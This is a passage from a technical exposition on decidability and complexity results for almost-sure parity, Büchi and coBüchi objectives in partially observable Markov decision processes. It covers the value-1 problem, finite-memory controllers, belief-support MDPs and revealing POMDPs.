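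$$A(w)=\tfrac12\,u(w)+\tfrac12\,\bigl(1-l(w)\bigr).$$

After a small adjustment for zeros at the end, the acceptance probability is exactly 1/2 if and only if the two strings match. So no algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability exactly 1/2.

Running two copies side by side gives an automaton that accepts with probability $A(w)(1-A(w))$. This product is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only when $A(w)=1/2$, so threshold questions are also undecidable. Fijalkow notes that this holds whether the probability must reach the threshold or strictly exceed it.

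The rest of the proof turns "above 1/2" into "close to 1". A new automaton tosses a fair coin and goes to a left or a right state. It then runs $A$ on $w$ repeatedly. On the left, it stays if $A$ accepts and goes back to the start if $A$ rejects, while on the right it does the opposite. If $A$ accepts $w$ with probability $x$, then after $n$ trials the odds of being on the left rather than the right are

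$$\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{n}\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

With $x=0.6$ and ten trials, the odds are about 58 to 1 in favor of the left. A final letter makes the automaton accept on the left, reject on the right, and toss the coin again if it is back at the start. Most attempts end back at the start (on average, about 325 are needed before one survives ten trials), but a word can contain as many attempts as necessary. So if $A$ accepts some word with probability above 1/2, the new automaton has value 1. If $A$ accepts no word with probability above 1/2, the left is never more likely than the right, and the new value is at most 1/2.

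Hence no algorithm can tell automata with value 1 from those with value at most 1/2, even if it may give any answer, or none, for values in between.

The value-1 problem is also harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm this. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014) places the value-1 problem on the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a ranking of undecidable problems in which the halting problem is on the first. No procedure can confirm every "yes" answer to the value-1 problem, or every "no" answer, even with unlimited time.

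### From automata to goals and traps

Belly and colleagues connect the value-1 problem to the goal-and-trap objective by replacing the "unready" and "ready" states of their example with a copy of an arbitrary probabilistic automaton. From the start, the agent enters the automaton's initial state. Each letter it then plays has probability 1/2 of sending it back to the start. Otherwise the automaton moves as usual, and the agent gets the same signal whatever the new state is. Committing takes the agent to the goal if the automaton is in an accepting state and to the trap if it isn't. The priorities are the same as before.

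Suppose the automaton has value 1. Then for every $n$ there is a word $w_n$ that it accepts with probability at least $1-1/2^n$. In round $n$, the agent tries to play $w_n$ in full, starting over whenever it is sent back to the start. This may take a huge number of attempts if the word is long, but the agent eventually finishes it. Since every state is equally likely to send the agent back, the interruptions don't change the probability of acceptance, and the agent enters the trap with probability at most $1/2^n$ when it commits. The expected number of trap entries is again at most 1, and the policy succeeds with probability 1.

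Now suppose the value is below 1, so it is at most $1-\alpha$ for some $\alpha > 0$. After any word the agent plays, committing leads to the trap with probability at least $\alpha$. If the agent commits infinitely often, it enters the trap infinitely often with probability 1. If it commits only finitely often, it stops visiting the goal. Every policy therefore succeeds with probability 0.

A winning policy thus exists exactly when the automaton has value 1, so an algorithm that could decide whether such a policy exists could also decide whether the automaton has value 1. Belly and colleagues conclude that the almost-sure question is undecidable for priorities 1, 2 and 3. It remains undecidable in weakly revealing POMDPs, where the agent knows its exact state infinitely often with probability 1, because the agent in this construction keeps returning to a start state it can recognize.

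The best achievable probability in this construction is always either 0 or 1. An algorithm that could estimate it even to within 0.49 would solve the value-1 problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

The construction also shows that the answer can depend on the exact probabilities. If we replace the runs of $A$ in the left-and-right automaton from Fijalkow's proof with tosses of a biased coin that succeeds with probability $x$, the automaton has value 1 for $x=0.51$ and 1/2 for $x=0.5$. Inserting these two versions into the construction of Belly and colleagues gives two POMDPs with the same states, signals and possible transitions. The agent can succeed with probability 1 in one and can't succeed at all in the other. A method whose output depends only on which transitions are possible therefore can't distinguish the two POMDPs.

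### Traps without a goal

This construction doesn't show that the coBüchi half alone is undecidable, since an agent that only has to avoid traps can refuse to commit. Baier and colleagues use a different argument, which starts from a result of Madani, Hanks and Condon about automata that either accept some word with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ or accept every word with probability at most $\varepsilon$, for a fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. No algorithm can always determine which is the case.

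Suppose an agent runs the automaton on words in blocks, with $k_j$ runs in block $j$, and let $p$ be the probability that the automaton accepts on each run. Baier and colleagues build an objective that the agent can meet only if

$$\sum_j (1-p)^{k_j}<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j (1-\varepsilon)^{k_j}=\infty.$$

The condition on the left requires the blocks to be long enough that only finitely many lack an accepted word. The condition on the right keeps them from growing too quickly. If $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the sum on the left is at least as large as the sum on the right, so the two conditions can't both hold.

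If $p$ is above $1-\varepsilon$, the agent can satisfy both conditions by using two blocks of one run, four blocks of two runs, eight blocks of three runs and so on. The sums then become $\sum_i (2(1-p))^i$, which is finite because $1-p$ is below 1/2, and $\sum_i (2(1-\varepsilon))^i$, which is infinite because $1-\varepsilon$ is above 1/2.

This proves that it is undecidable whether an agent can meet a Büchi objective with positive probability. Baier and colleagues also show how to build, for any such automaton, another that accepts exactly the infinite words the original rejects. The original therefore accepts some word exactly when some word makes the new automaton visit its accepting states only finitely often with probability 1, which is an almost-sure coBüchi condition.

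### What undecidability leaves open

For any single POMDP, the answer is "yes" or "no", and a program that just prints the right word is a correct algorithm for it. So the proofs don't imply that a particular maze is hard, and Grid is an easy one.

The value-1 problem can also be solved for whole classes of automata. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) gives an algorithm that solves it in polynomial space for "leaktight" automata, a class that includes all automata without randomness. Another algorithm checks whether an automaton is leaktight. According to Fijalkow, this class contained every other class for which anyone had solved the problem by 2014. The 2011 paper also shows that the problem is undecidable even for automata with a single probabilistic transition, so counting these transitions isn't enough to recognize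 the hard cases.

A solver can also settle many cases, though not all. Belly and colleagues suggest first assuming that the agent can see the state, which gives an MDP that a solver can analyze in polynomial time. If the agent can't succeed even then, it can't succeed with less information. A solver can also search through finite controllers of increasing size, and any controller that works proves that the agent can succeed. Neither test settles their five-state example, because the agent would succeed if it could see the state, but no finite controller works.

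It can still be possible to write down a good policy even though the problem is undecidable. In the construction with the automaton, the agent can prepare for round $n$ by listing all words in order of length and calculating the acceptance probability of each until it finds one above $1-1/2^n$. This one program succeeds with probability 1 whenever any policy does, but no algorithm can determine in general whether the search ends in every round.

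The program needs unlimited memory, as does any policy that succeeds in the five-state example. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol point out that the undecidability proofs for almost-sure success depend on policies with unlimited memory, while any controller built in practice has finite memory. The threshold questions remain undecidable for finite-memory controllers, because playing a finite word takes only finite memory.

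## Proofs for controllers with finite memory

The almost-sure question becomes decidable when the agent may use only finite memory. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol proved this for every parity objective in 2013, and a journal version followed in 2016. For a POMDP with $|S|$ states and an objective with $d$ priorities, if some finite-memory controller succeeds with probability 1, then so does one with at most $2^{3\cdot d\cdot |S|}$ memory states. Their algorithm decides whether such a controller exists, and builds one if it does, in time $2^{O(|S|\cdot d)}$.

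| Question | Any policy | Finite-memory controllers only |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi, almost-sure | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi, almost-sure | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity, almost-sure | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity, with positive probability | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity, limit-sure | undecidable | undecidable |
| Parity, threshold | undecidable | undecidable |

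The limit-sure and threshold questions stay undecidable for controllers with finite memory because the proofs need only finite words, which such controllers can play.

### Why a given controller is easy to check

A finite-memory controller has a finite set of memory states. In memory state $m$ it picks action $a$ with probability $\alpha(m)(a)$. The environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ and gives the signal $o(s')$, and the controller moves to memory state $m'$ with probability $\mu(m,o(s'),a)(m')$. The chance that the pair $(s,m)$ turns into $(s',m')$ is therefore

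$$P\bigl((s',m')\mid(s,m)\bigr)=\sum_a \alpha(m)(a)\cdot T(s,a)(s')\cdot\mu(m,o(s'),a)(m').$$

Once the controller is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, so these pairs form a finite Markov chain.

A recurrent class is a set of pairs that the chain never leaves once it has entered, and in which every pair can reach every other. With probability 1, the chain ends up in some recurrent class and then visits each of its pairs infinitely often. The finite part of the run before that doesn't affect a parity objective. The controller therefore succeeds with probability 1 exactly when the highest priority in every reachable recurrent class is even. For the goal-and-trap objective, this means each reachable recurrent class contains the goal and no trap.

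In the one-trap version of Grid, the trap is either to the right of the starting corner or below it. A controller can begin the first lap by going right. If it hits the trap, it begins all later laps by going down, and otherwise it begins them by going right. The chain has two reachable recurrent classes, one for each layout, and both are trap-free laps of seven cells. The trap that the agent may hit on the first lap is in neither class.

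Finding the recurrent classes takes a standard graph search, which is fast. The hard part is finding the controller.

### Six states that look alike

For almost-sure Büchi objectives, the agent only needs to remember its belief support. Earlier algorithms for POMDPs relied on this, but it isn't true for coBüchi objectives. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol show this with the six-state example mentioned earlier, in which the agent always gets the same signal. The agent starts in each of the six states with probability 1/6, and the two bad states are $Y$ and $Y'$.

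| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y (bad) | X or Z, each with probability 1/2 | the same |
| Y′ (bad) | X′ or Z′, each with probability 1/2 | the same |

Each of the six states appears in both the column for action a and the column for action b. So if the agent could be in any of the six before a move, it could be in any of them afterwards, and the belief support never changes.

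A policy that looks only at the belief support must therefore act the same way at every step. It can always play a, always play b, or choose between them at random. All three fail because in each case the six states form a single recurrent class, which includes $Y$ and $Y'$. An agent that always plays a or always plays b spends 40% of its time in bad states, and one that chooses between them with equal probability spends one third of its time there.

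Alternating between a and b succeeds. If the agent is in $X$ when it plays a, it moves to $X'$, and b returns it to $X$, so it repeats this loop forever. Likewise, if it is in $Z'$ when it plays a, it alternates between $Z'$ and $Z$ forever. From any other position it soon reaches a bad state, but each visit to a bad state has a 1/2 chance of putting it into one of these loops. On average, the agent visits bad states 4/3 times over the infinite run.

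This controller has two memory states, "a due" and "b due". So the agent has to remember which step of its plan comes next, as well as where it might be.

The exact belief does contain this information. After ten alternating moves, the agent has a 98% chance of being in one of the loops, and the belief assigns that probability to the two states that are safe for the next action. But the other four states still have small probabilities, so the support contains all six.

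The example holds even if the agent can see when it enters a bad state. In a second version, $Y$ and $Y'$ sometimes lead to a seventh state with its own signal. This is the only state the agent must not visit infinitely often. Policies that depend only on the support still fail, and alternating still works.

### From parity to coBüchi

The algorithm first turns the parity objective into a coBüchi objective on a larger POMDP. For the goal-and-trap objective, it makes two copies of the POMDP and adds a permanent success state. The agent starts in the first copy and can't tell the copies apart.

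In the first copy, each visit to the goal sends the agent to the success state with probability 1/2, and each visit to a trap sends it to the second copy with probability 1/2. No transition leads back to the first copy. The bad states are the ordinary cells of the first copy and the traps of the second.

To see why this works, consider how a controller can behave in the long run:

- If it keeps visiting the goal and avoids traps, it either reaches the success state or is in the second copy, where only traps are bad.
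- If it keeps visiting traps, it has some chance of moving to the second copy, where it visits bad states infinitely often.
- If it stops visiting both, it has some chance of still being in the first copy, where ordinary cells are bad.

So a controller succeeds with probability 1 in the new POMDP exactly when it does in the old one. The 33 states of the 4×4 Grid become 67, the size that Chatterjee and colleagues report for their solver. With $d$ priorities, the construction needs about $d/2$ copies.

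### What to remember besides the support

Suppose we have a successful controller with a million memory states. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol shrink it by giving each memory state a record with three parts:

- the belief support;
- for each state $s$ of the POMDP, a flag that is 1 if $s$ together with this memory state belongs to a recurrent class;
- for each state $s$, the sets of priorities found in the recurrent classes that the chain can still reach from there.

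They then merge all memory states with the same record. In a merged state, the new controller chooses at random among all the actions the old one might have chosen in any of the original states.

Merging memory states is risky because it makes the agent play more actions than before. In the six-state example, both memory states have the same belief support. If we merged them for that reason, the agent would toss a coin between a and b, which fails. The flags distinguish the two memory states, since those of $X$ and $Z'$ are 1 when a is due, and those of $X'$ and $Z$ are 1 when b is due.

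The general proof follows the true state of the environment during a run of the merged controller. Once the true state's flag is 1, it stays 1, and the state's collection of priority sets can only shrink. With probability 1, the run reaches a state whose flag is 1. From then on, only one priority set remains, and the run never visits a priority outside it. The run can always reach every priority in the set, so it visits each one infinitely often. The merged controller therefore ends up with the same priority sets as the original, and it succeeds if the original did.

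Counting the records gives the memory bound. There are at most $2^{|S|}$ supports and $2^{|S|}$ patterns of flags. A coBüchi objective has two priorities, which form 4 possible sets and 16 possible collections of sets, so the third part of the record has at most $16^{|S|}=2^{4|S|}$ values. The product is $2^{6|S|}$. For a general parity objective, the copies multiply the number of states by about $d/2$, which gives the exponent in the theorem, $6\cdot\frac{d}{2}\cdot|S|=3\cdot d\cdot|S|$.

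For the 4×4 Grid, the theorem allows $2^{297}$ memory states, or about $10^{89}$. The actual solver stores much less.

### Finding the controller

The memory bound already makes the problem decidable. For each memory state, only the set of possible actions and memory updates matters, so there are finitely many cases to check. But checking them all would take doubly exponential time.

The algorithm instead builds a product POMDP in which the agent writes its own records. After each action and signal, the belief support updates automatically, and the agent chooses the flags and priority sets for its next record. Some choices break the rules and lead to permanent failure:

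- A flag may not drop from 1 to 0 along any possible transition.
- A collection of priority sets may not grow.
- A good state whose flag is 1 may not lead to a bad state.

Setting a flag to 1 on a good state then commits the agent to never entering a bad state again if it is currently in the flagged state. The agent can make this commitment without knowing which state it is in. In the six-state example, it can flag $X$ and $Z'$ when the next action is $a$, even though it might be in any of the six states.

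In the product, the agent sees its current record as a signal, so it needs no other memory. The signal also contains the belief support. Two computations remain, and both take polynomial time in the size of the product.

The first step finds the records from which the agent can avoid permanent failure. It removes every record where all actions carry some risk of failure, then every record where all actions risk leading to a removed one, and so on until there are no more to remove. The second step checks whether the agent can reach a flagged good state with probability 1 using only the remaining records. Once it gets there, the rules keep it out of bad states forever.

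The algorithm replaces the condition "only finitely often" with avoiding failure and reaching a target, and belief supports are enough for both. However, the size of the product is exponential in the size of the original POMDP.

### When the model's probabilities are wrong

The recurrent classes of a finite chain depend only on which transitions are possible, so a finite controller that succeeds in the model still succeeds if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the model has the right set of possible transitions. In the Hallway problem of Chatterjee and colleagues, one action in five has no effect. A finite controller that succeeds there also succeeds if the true rate is one in fifty or one in two.

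The probabilities still determine how many mistakes the agent makes. Suppose $Y$ leads to $X$ with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5 in the six-state example. Alternating still succeeds with probability 1, but an agent that is in $Y$ when $a$ is due now visits $Y$ 100 times on average, counting the current visit, instead of twice.

Getting the set of possible transitions wrong is much worse. In Grid, moves never slip. Suppose a real robot slips once in a thousand moves and lands in a random neighboring cell. In the one-trap version, the trap is next to the corner where every lap starts, so each lap has at least a fixed positive chance of hitting it. A robot that keeps returning to the goal now hits the trap infinitely often. The best probability of success falls from 1 to 0, even though the model was off by only 0.001.

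A model can also include a transition that never happens. If the model gives a door a 10% chance of opening at each step, a controller may reasonably wait for it to open, and will wait forever if the door is actually locked.

One response is to give only a range for each probability and let an opponent choose the values at every step. If the range for every possible transition excludes zero, the opponent can't remove any transitions, and the ordinary controller still works. If some ranges include zero, the problem becomes a game against the opponent. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji et al., 2026) proves that such models are equivalent to two-player games with hidden information, provided that the opponent can choose separately for each state and action. For these models too, it is undecidable whether a controller with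 unlimited memory can satisfy a coBüchi or parity objective almost surely.

Restricting the agent to finite memory helps in these games as well. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) shows that the almost-sure question is EXPTIME-complete if the agent has finite memory and the opponent sees the full state. The same should hold for POMDPs with ranges when the opponent sees the state, since translating between the two models requires no significant extra memory. If the opponent's view is also partial and its memory is unlimited, the question is undecidable even for an agent with finite memory.

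### Is finite memory all that practice needs?

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol call the finite-memory question the relevant one "for all practical purposes", since any real controller has finite memory. This is reasonable when the algorithm finds a controller, because that controller succeeds with probability 1.

In some classes of problems, finite memory is also enough whenever a solution exists. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) covers agents that see their position but don't know which of several environments they are in. If any policy succeeds with probability 1, so does one with at most $|Q|\cdot|E|\cdot 2^{|E|}$ memory states, where $|Q|$ is the number of positions and $|E|$ the number of environments. For 16 cells and two layouts, the bound is 128. Belly and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough in weakly revealing POMDPs with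 priorities 0, 1 and 2, but the goal-and-trap objective needs priority 3, so this result doesn't cover it.

The answer "no" does not distinguish a controller that rarely enters the trap from one that enters it every time, because both fail the almost-sure criterion. In the five-state example where the agent waits longer every round, the algorithm correctly answers that no finite controller succeeds. But a controller that always waits for 20 blanks enters the trap only about once per million commitments.

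The policy with unlimited memory isn't impractical either. It can wait for $2\log_2 n$ blanks in round $n$, so it needs to store only the round number and the number of blanks so far. A trillion steps cover a little over ten thousand rounds on average, which requires 19 bits, 14 for the round number and 5 for the blanks. The memory grows without limit, but too slowly to matter within the lifetime of any machine.

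However, a finite controller can be far too big to build. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger construct POMDPs from loops whose lengths are the first $n$ prime numbers. The agent starts in an unknown loop. Each move takes it one step further or returns it to the start, with probability 1/2 each, and it can recognize the start. At the end of loop $i$, action $i$ is fatal. An "exit" action is fatal everywhere except at the ends of loops.

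To be certain of staying safe, the agent must count its steps since the start. Some numbered action is always safe unless the count is a multiple of all the primes, in which case the agent must exit. With ten loops, the POMDP has 131 states, and a controller needs at least 6,469,693,230 memory states, the product of the first ten primes. Nearly all of this memory is for streaks that will never occur in practice, because the chance of going even 100 steps without returning to the start is $1/2^{100}$. To succeed with probability 1 over an infinite run, the agent must still be ready for them.

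So the line between finite and infinite memory is a poor guide to what one can build. A more practical question might be whether finite controllers can make mistakes as rare as we like, even if they never stop making them. No algorithm can answer this in general. In the construction from the previous section, the agent plays a word to a probabilistic automaton and then commits. A finite controller can play the same word in every round, so finite controllers can push the share of commitments that end in a trap below every positive bound exactly when the automaton has value 1. Deciding whether an automaton has value 1 is the value-1 problem, which is undecidable.

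## Proofs for environments that sometimes reveal the state

One can limit how long the agent can remain unsure of its state instead of limiting its memory. Belief supports fail in the earlier examples because evidence builds up over many steps and the support doesn't record it. When the agent learns its exact state, that evidence stops mattering because all the probability is on one state. Belly and colleagues work out how often this has to happen for supports alone to give the right answer.

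### The belief-support MDP

Their method turns the POMDP into a finite model that the agent can see completely, the belief-support MDP. Its states are the belief supports of the POMDP. If the agent has support $b$, plays action $a$ and receives signal $s$, its new support is

$$\mathcal{B}(b,a,s)=\{q' : \text{some } q\in b \text{ can move to } q' \text{ under } a \text{ while giving } s\}.$$

In the belief-support MDP, action $a$ leads from $b$ to every support that some signal could produce, each with equal probability. The priority of a support is the highest priority of any state in it:

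$$p_{\mathcal{B}}(b)=\max\{p(q) : q\in b\}.$$

A support that contains a trap therefore counts as a trap, even if the agent is almost certainly somewhere else. A support with the goal and no trap counts as the goal.

The last step is to check whether some policy satisfies the parity objective with probability 1 in this MDP. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, which has up to $2^{|S|}-1$ states. The agent needs to remember only its current support, not the flags and priority sets that the finite-memory algorithm adds.

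In general, this method can give wrong answers. Belly and colleagues show this with two states that give the same signal, a goal with priority 2 and a dead end with priority 1. Whatever the agent does, each step from the goal has some chance, say 1/2, of taking it to the dead end, which it can never leave. With probability 1, the agent eventually stops visiting the goal. But it never finds out that it has reached the dead end, so after the first step its support is always {goal, dead end}. This support has priority 2, so the method wrongly classifies the agent as successful.

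Other priorities produce the opposite error. If the first state is a trap and the agent eventually leaves it for a permanent goal, every policy succeeds, but the support has priority 3 and the method returns "no". Using the lowest priority in each support would fix both cases but break others. If the first state is the goal and the second is a permanent trap, the lowest priority is 2 and the method wrongly returns "yes".

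The method can also fail because it assumes that every possible signal will eventually arrive. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent permanently in either a trap or a harmless cell. The trap always gives a blank signal, while the harmless cell gives a blank or a bell with equal probability. Until the agent hears a bell, its support contains both cells. In the belief-support MDP, every step from this support has a positive chance of a bell, so with probability 1 the bell comes and reveals that the agent is in the harmless cell. In the POMDP, the agent has a 1/2 chance of being in the trap, where it never hears a bell.

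Belly and colleagues give a similar example, in which the belief-support MDP reaches a support with probability 1 and the POMDP doesn't. Yet they state that for coBüchi objectives a "yes" is reliable in every POMDP. The bell example contradicts this, since the method answers "yes" when the agent's chance of escaping the trap is 1/2. Their main theorems all assume that the environment reveals the state, so they don't depend on that statement.

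### Weak and strong revelation

A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent knows its exact state infinitely often with probability 1. This means the agent keeps returning to supports that contain only one state. The five-state example in which the agent waits longer every round is weakly revealing, because the agent keeps returning to a start state that has its own signal.

A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance, however small, of producing a signal that only the new state can give. The five-state example is not strongly revealing, because no signal reveals the transition from "unready" to "ready". Every strongly revealing POMDP is also weakly revealing.

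This definition needs signals that can vary between visits to the same state. If each state gives one fixed signal, a state that is sometimes revealed is always revealed. Asadi and colleagues note in *Revealing POMDPs* that strongly revealing POMDPs with fixed signals are therefore just MDPs. Folding a noisy sensor reading into the state can lose the revealing property, because it creates a separate state for each unclear reading, and nothing ever reveals those states.

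Strong revelation is easy to check, one transition at a time, but deciding whether a POMDP is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete because the condition must hold under every policy.

A weakly revealing POMDP reveals its state infinitely often, but it may do so very rarely. Belly and colleagues construct one with one action, $n$ signals and $n+2$ states whose support works like a binary counter. The counter starts at $2^n-1$, and at each step only one of the signals lowers it by one. The others leave it unchanged or reset it to $2^n-1$. The agent knows its state only when the counter reaches zero. With 22 states, reaching zero takes more than a million steps even if every signal lowers the counter.

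### When supports are enough

Belly and colleagues prove the following about whether a policy can satisfy a parity objective with probability 1:

| Priorities | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| 1, 2, 3 (goal-and-trap) | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| any | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

In every EXPTIME-complete case, the belief-support MDP gives the correct answer, and a winning policy needs only the current support. Since supports ignore exact probabilities, the answer depends only on which transitions and signals are possible. In the undecidability proofs, by contrast, a tiny change in a coin's bias could reverse the answer.

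The proof that a "yes" is reliable needs only weak revelation. Suppose a policy wins in the belief-support MDP. Memoryless policies are enough for parity objectives in MDPs, so we can assume that it chooses its actions from the current support alone. When the agent follows this policy in the POMDP, it learns its exact state infinitely often, so it recognizes some state $q$ infinitely often. Each time, its belief puts all the probability on $q$, and the policy continues in the same way. Whatever could happen after one revelation of $q$ can therefore happen after the next with the same probability.

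If a support recurs forever and $r$ is any state in it, then after each revelation of $q$ the agent has some fixed chance of reaching $r$, perhaps one in a million. With infinitely many attempts, it reaches $r$ infinitely often. The agent therefore visits every state in a recurring support infinitely often. The maximum is the right choice because the highest priority in the recurring supports is the highest one the agent actually keeps visiting. The two-state example has no such fixed chance, because the chance of still being at the goal halves at each step and no revelation restores it.

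The other direction is harder to prove. If some policy succeeds in the POMDP, possibly with unlimited memory, the belief-support MDP must have a winning policy too. Under strong revelation, Belly and colleagues build one as follows. In the long run, the successful policy stays within some set $R$ of states whose highest priority is even. When the agent knows that it is in a state of $R$, it tries to follow a path within $R$ to a state with that highest priority, which requires a revelation after every move. Strong revelation guarantees that this sometimes works. If a move brings no revelation, the agent keeps its whole support inside $R$ until the next one. This must be possible, because otherwise the original policy would have at least a fixed chance of leaving $R$ each time it made the same move from the same state, and it would leave again and again.

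Under weak revelation, the agent isn't guaranteed a revelation after every move, so it may have to pass through supports that contain more than one state. With priorities 0, 1 and 2, this causes no problem. Consider a state that a successful policy recognizes infinitely often. If the agent can avoid priority 1 forever from there, it can do so using supports. If it can't, the successful policy must visit priority 1 infinitely often, so it must also visit priority 2 infinitely often. A support that contains a priority-2 state has priority 2, because no priority is higher.

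The problem remains EXPTIME-hard even with revelations. To prove this, Belly and colleagues start from an arbitrary POMDP in which the agent must never enter a bad state. They split each transition into three versions: an ordinary one, one that reveals the new state, and one that visibly resets the agent to the beginning. For any number of steps, infinitely many stretches without revelations or resets last at least that long. An agent that can't stay safe without them therefore enters bad states infinitely often.

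Belly and colleagues show that in games against an opponent, it also remains undecidable whether a player can satisfy a coBüchi objective almost surely under strong revelation, where every transition has a chance of revealing the new state. In their construction, the opponent feeds words to a probabilistic automaton and then claims that the automaton has reached an accepting state. The game moves to a bad state if the claim is correct, and the opponent loses if it is false. Either player can restart the round by correctly naming the current state. A revelation therefore only leads to a restart, and the opponent can keep trying until it finishes a word without a revelation.

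### Goals, traps and the Grid benchmark

The goal-and-trap objective needs priorities 1, 2 and 3, so under weak revelation the method can miss a policy that works. In the five-state example, the agent's only possible belief supports are {start}, {unready, ready} and {goal, trap}, with priorities 1, 1 and 3. None is even, so the method returns "no", although a policy that waits longer every round succeeds with probability 1. The result is still "no" if the goal and the trap give separate signals, because in the belief-support MDP the agent then reaches the trap with probability 1/2 each time it commits.

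A "no" answer is inconclusive, but a "yes" is still reliable because the first half of the proof works for all priorities. A solver for weakly revealing POMDPs can therefore use any policy that the method finds.

The five-state example becomes simple if we make it strongly revealing. Suppose each wait has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an extra signal that shows whether the agent is ready. The agent can wait for a signal showing that it is ready and only then commit, so it never enters the trap and doesn't have to count anything.

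Grid, the benchmark of Chatterjee and colleagues, is neither strongly nor weakly revealing. Its ordinary cells all give the same fixed signal, which rules out strong revelation. The agent restarts in a known corner each time it reaches the goal, but this doesn't make Grid weakly revealing, because the layout stays the same and the agent learns only its position. If both layouts share a trap-free route, an agent could follow it forever without learning which layout it is in.

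Even a restart that revealed the map wouldn't guarantee weak revelation, which has to hold for every policy, including useless ones. An agent can avoid the restart by pushing against the corner wall forever. It then never reaches the goal, and its support always contains both corners.

The belief-support MDP nevertheless gives the right answer on Grid, which shows that revelation, though sufficient for the method to work, isn't necessary. Two cells in the same support always give the same signal, so they have the same priority, and taking the maximum priority changes nothing. Each signal either settles the layout or gives no information about it, so uncertainty about the layout can't shrink gradually, and neither of the earlier errors can occur.

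### Adding revelations to any POMDP

The theorem about strong revelation is also useful for POMDPs that reveal nothing. Belly and colleagues modify an arbitrary POMDP so that every step has a small chance of an extra signal identifying the new state. The modified POMDP is strongly revealing, so an algorithm can decide whether any policy succeeds there with probability 1. If no policy does, none succeeds in the original either, because a policy that worked in the original would also work in the modified POMDP by ignoring the extra signals.

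The size of the added chance, whether one in a million or one in two, does not affect the answer, because the belief-support MDP records only what is possible.

A "yes" proves nothing about the original environment. In the one-trap version of Grid where traps give the same signal as ordinary cells, the best probability of success is 1/2. With added revelations, the agent can wait in the corner until a signal reveals the layout and then take the safe route forever, so the test answers "yes". The test also doesn't help with the undecidable construction based on a probabilistic automaton. There, the agent can keep playing letters until a revelation shows that the automaton is in an accepting state, and then commit. The answer is therefore "yes" whenever the automaton can reach an accepting state, whether or not it has value 1.

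The polynomial-time test, which assumes that the agent *always* sees its state, rules out fewer POMDPs. Suppose the agent's first move takes it to one of two rooms that look alike. It must then take the left door in one room and the right door in the other, and it can't undo a mistake. An agent that always sees its state succeeds. An agent with occasional revelations might not get one in time, so it can't succeed with probability 1, and neither can the original agent. Belly and colleagues therefore recommend running the exponential test if the polynomial-time one returns "yes".

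### Probabilities and average rewards

Even if no policy succeeds with probability 1, we may want to know the highest probability of success that the agent can achieve. No algorithm can estimate this probability for general POMDPs. Asadi and colleagues show that an algorithm can estimate it in exponential time for strongly revealing POMDPs, for every parity objective. They also prove that in these POMDPs there is always a policy that achieves the highest probability exactly, so almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide.

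In the earlier example with "wait" and "commit", the two differed because the agent could never be sure that committing was safe. If every transition sometimes reveals the new state, the agent can wait until it knows that committing is safe, and then succeed with probability 1.

The algorithm is based on an objective called belief-reachability, which requires the agent to reach a target state and know for certain, at that moment, that it is there. Asadi and colleagues choose as targets all states from which an agent that knows its state can satisfy the parity objective with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the parity objective then equals that of knowingly reaching one of these targets.

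The best probability of success can't be lower than the best probability of reaching a target, because an agent that recognizes a target can switch to a policy that succeeds from there. It can't be higher either, because almost every successful run reaches a target. Along almost every such run, the agent's chance of success, given everything it has observed, tends to 1. The environment keeps revealing states, and there are only finitely many of them, so at some point the agent must learn that it is in a state from which its best probability of success is 1. By the result on limit-sure satisfaction, that state is a target.

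Asadi and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent will reach a target and know it has. They consider "reliable" actions, which don't lower the agent's best chance of doing so. An agent that picks randomly among these actions has at least a fixed chance, within a fixed number of steps, of learning either that it has reached a target or that it no longer can. Looking a limited number of steps ahead therefore causes only a small error. The algorithm does this calculation for a finite selection of beliefs instead of the whole continuum.

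Similar results hold for long-run average reward, which no algorithm can approximate in general POMDPs either. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves that approximating it is EXPTIME-complete under strong revelation. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is already EXPTIME-hard for any fixed error below 1/2.

The proof divides the belief-support MDP into regions in which the agent can stay forever while moving between all the supports. Any state that appears in a support of such a region can also be revealed there. The agent can wait for a revelation and then steer to any of these states, so the best average it can achieve in the region doesn't depend on its belief when it arrived. The remaining problem is to reach a region with a good average. But as before, a good average doesn't guarantee that the agent ever stops entering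 traps.

### How common is revelation?

Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is "a commonly occurring phenomenon" and leave the question to future work. Their main example is a system that has a small chance of resetting at every step, and the agent can see when it resets.

The strongest support for the conjecture comes from Asadi and colleagues' work on average reward. They describe a system with several variables, each monitored by its own sensor, which reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, sometimes they all work at once and the agent learns the whole state. With ten sensors that each work half the time, this happens about once in a thousand steps. Any positive chance is enough for strong revelation, so the sensors can be very unreliable.

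However, they must not give false readings. The wall sensor from the earlier example never rules out either cell, so it never reveals the state. Belly and colleagues had the same problem with the tiger example, where listening gives only noisy hints. They had to add signals that identify the tiger's door with certainty, which they acknowledge makes the objective easier.

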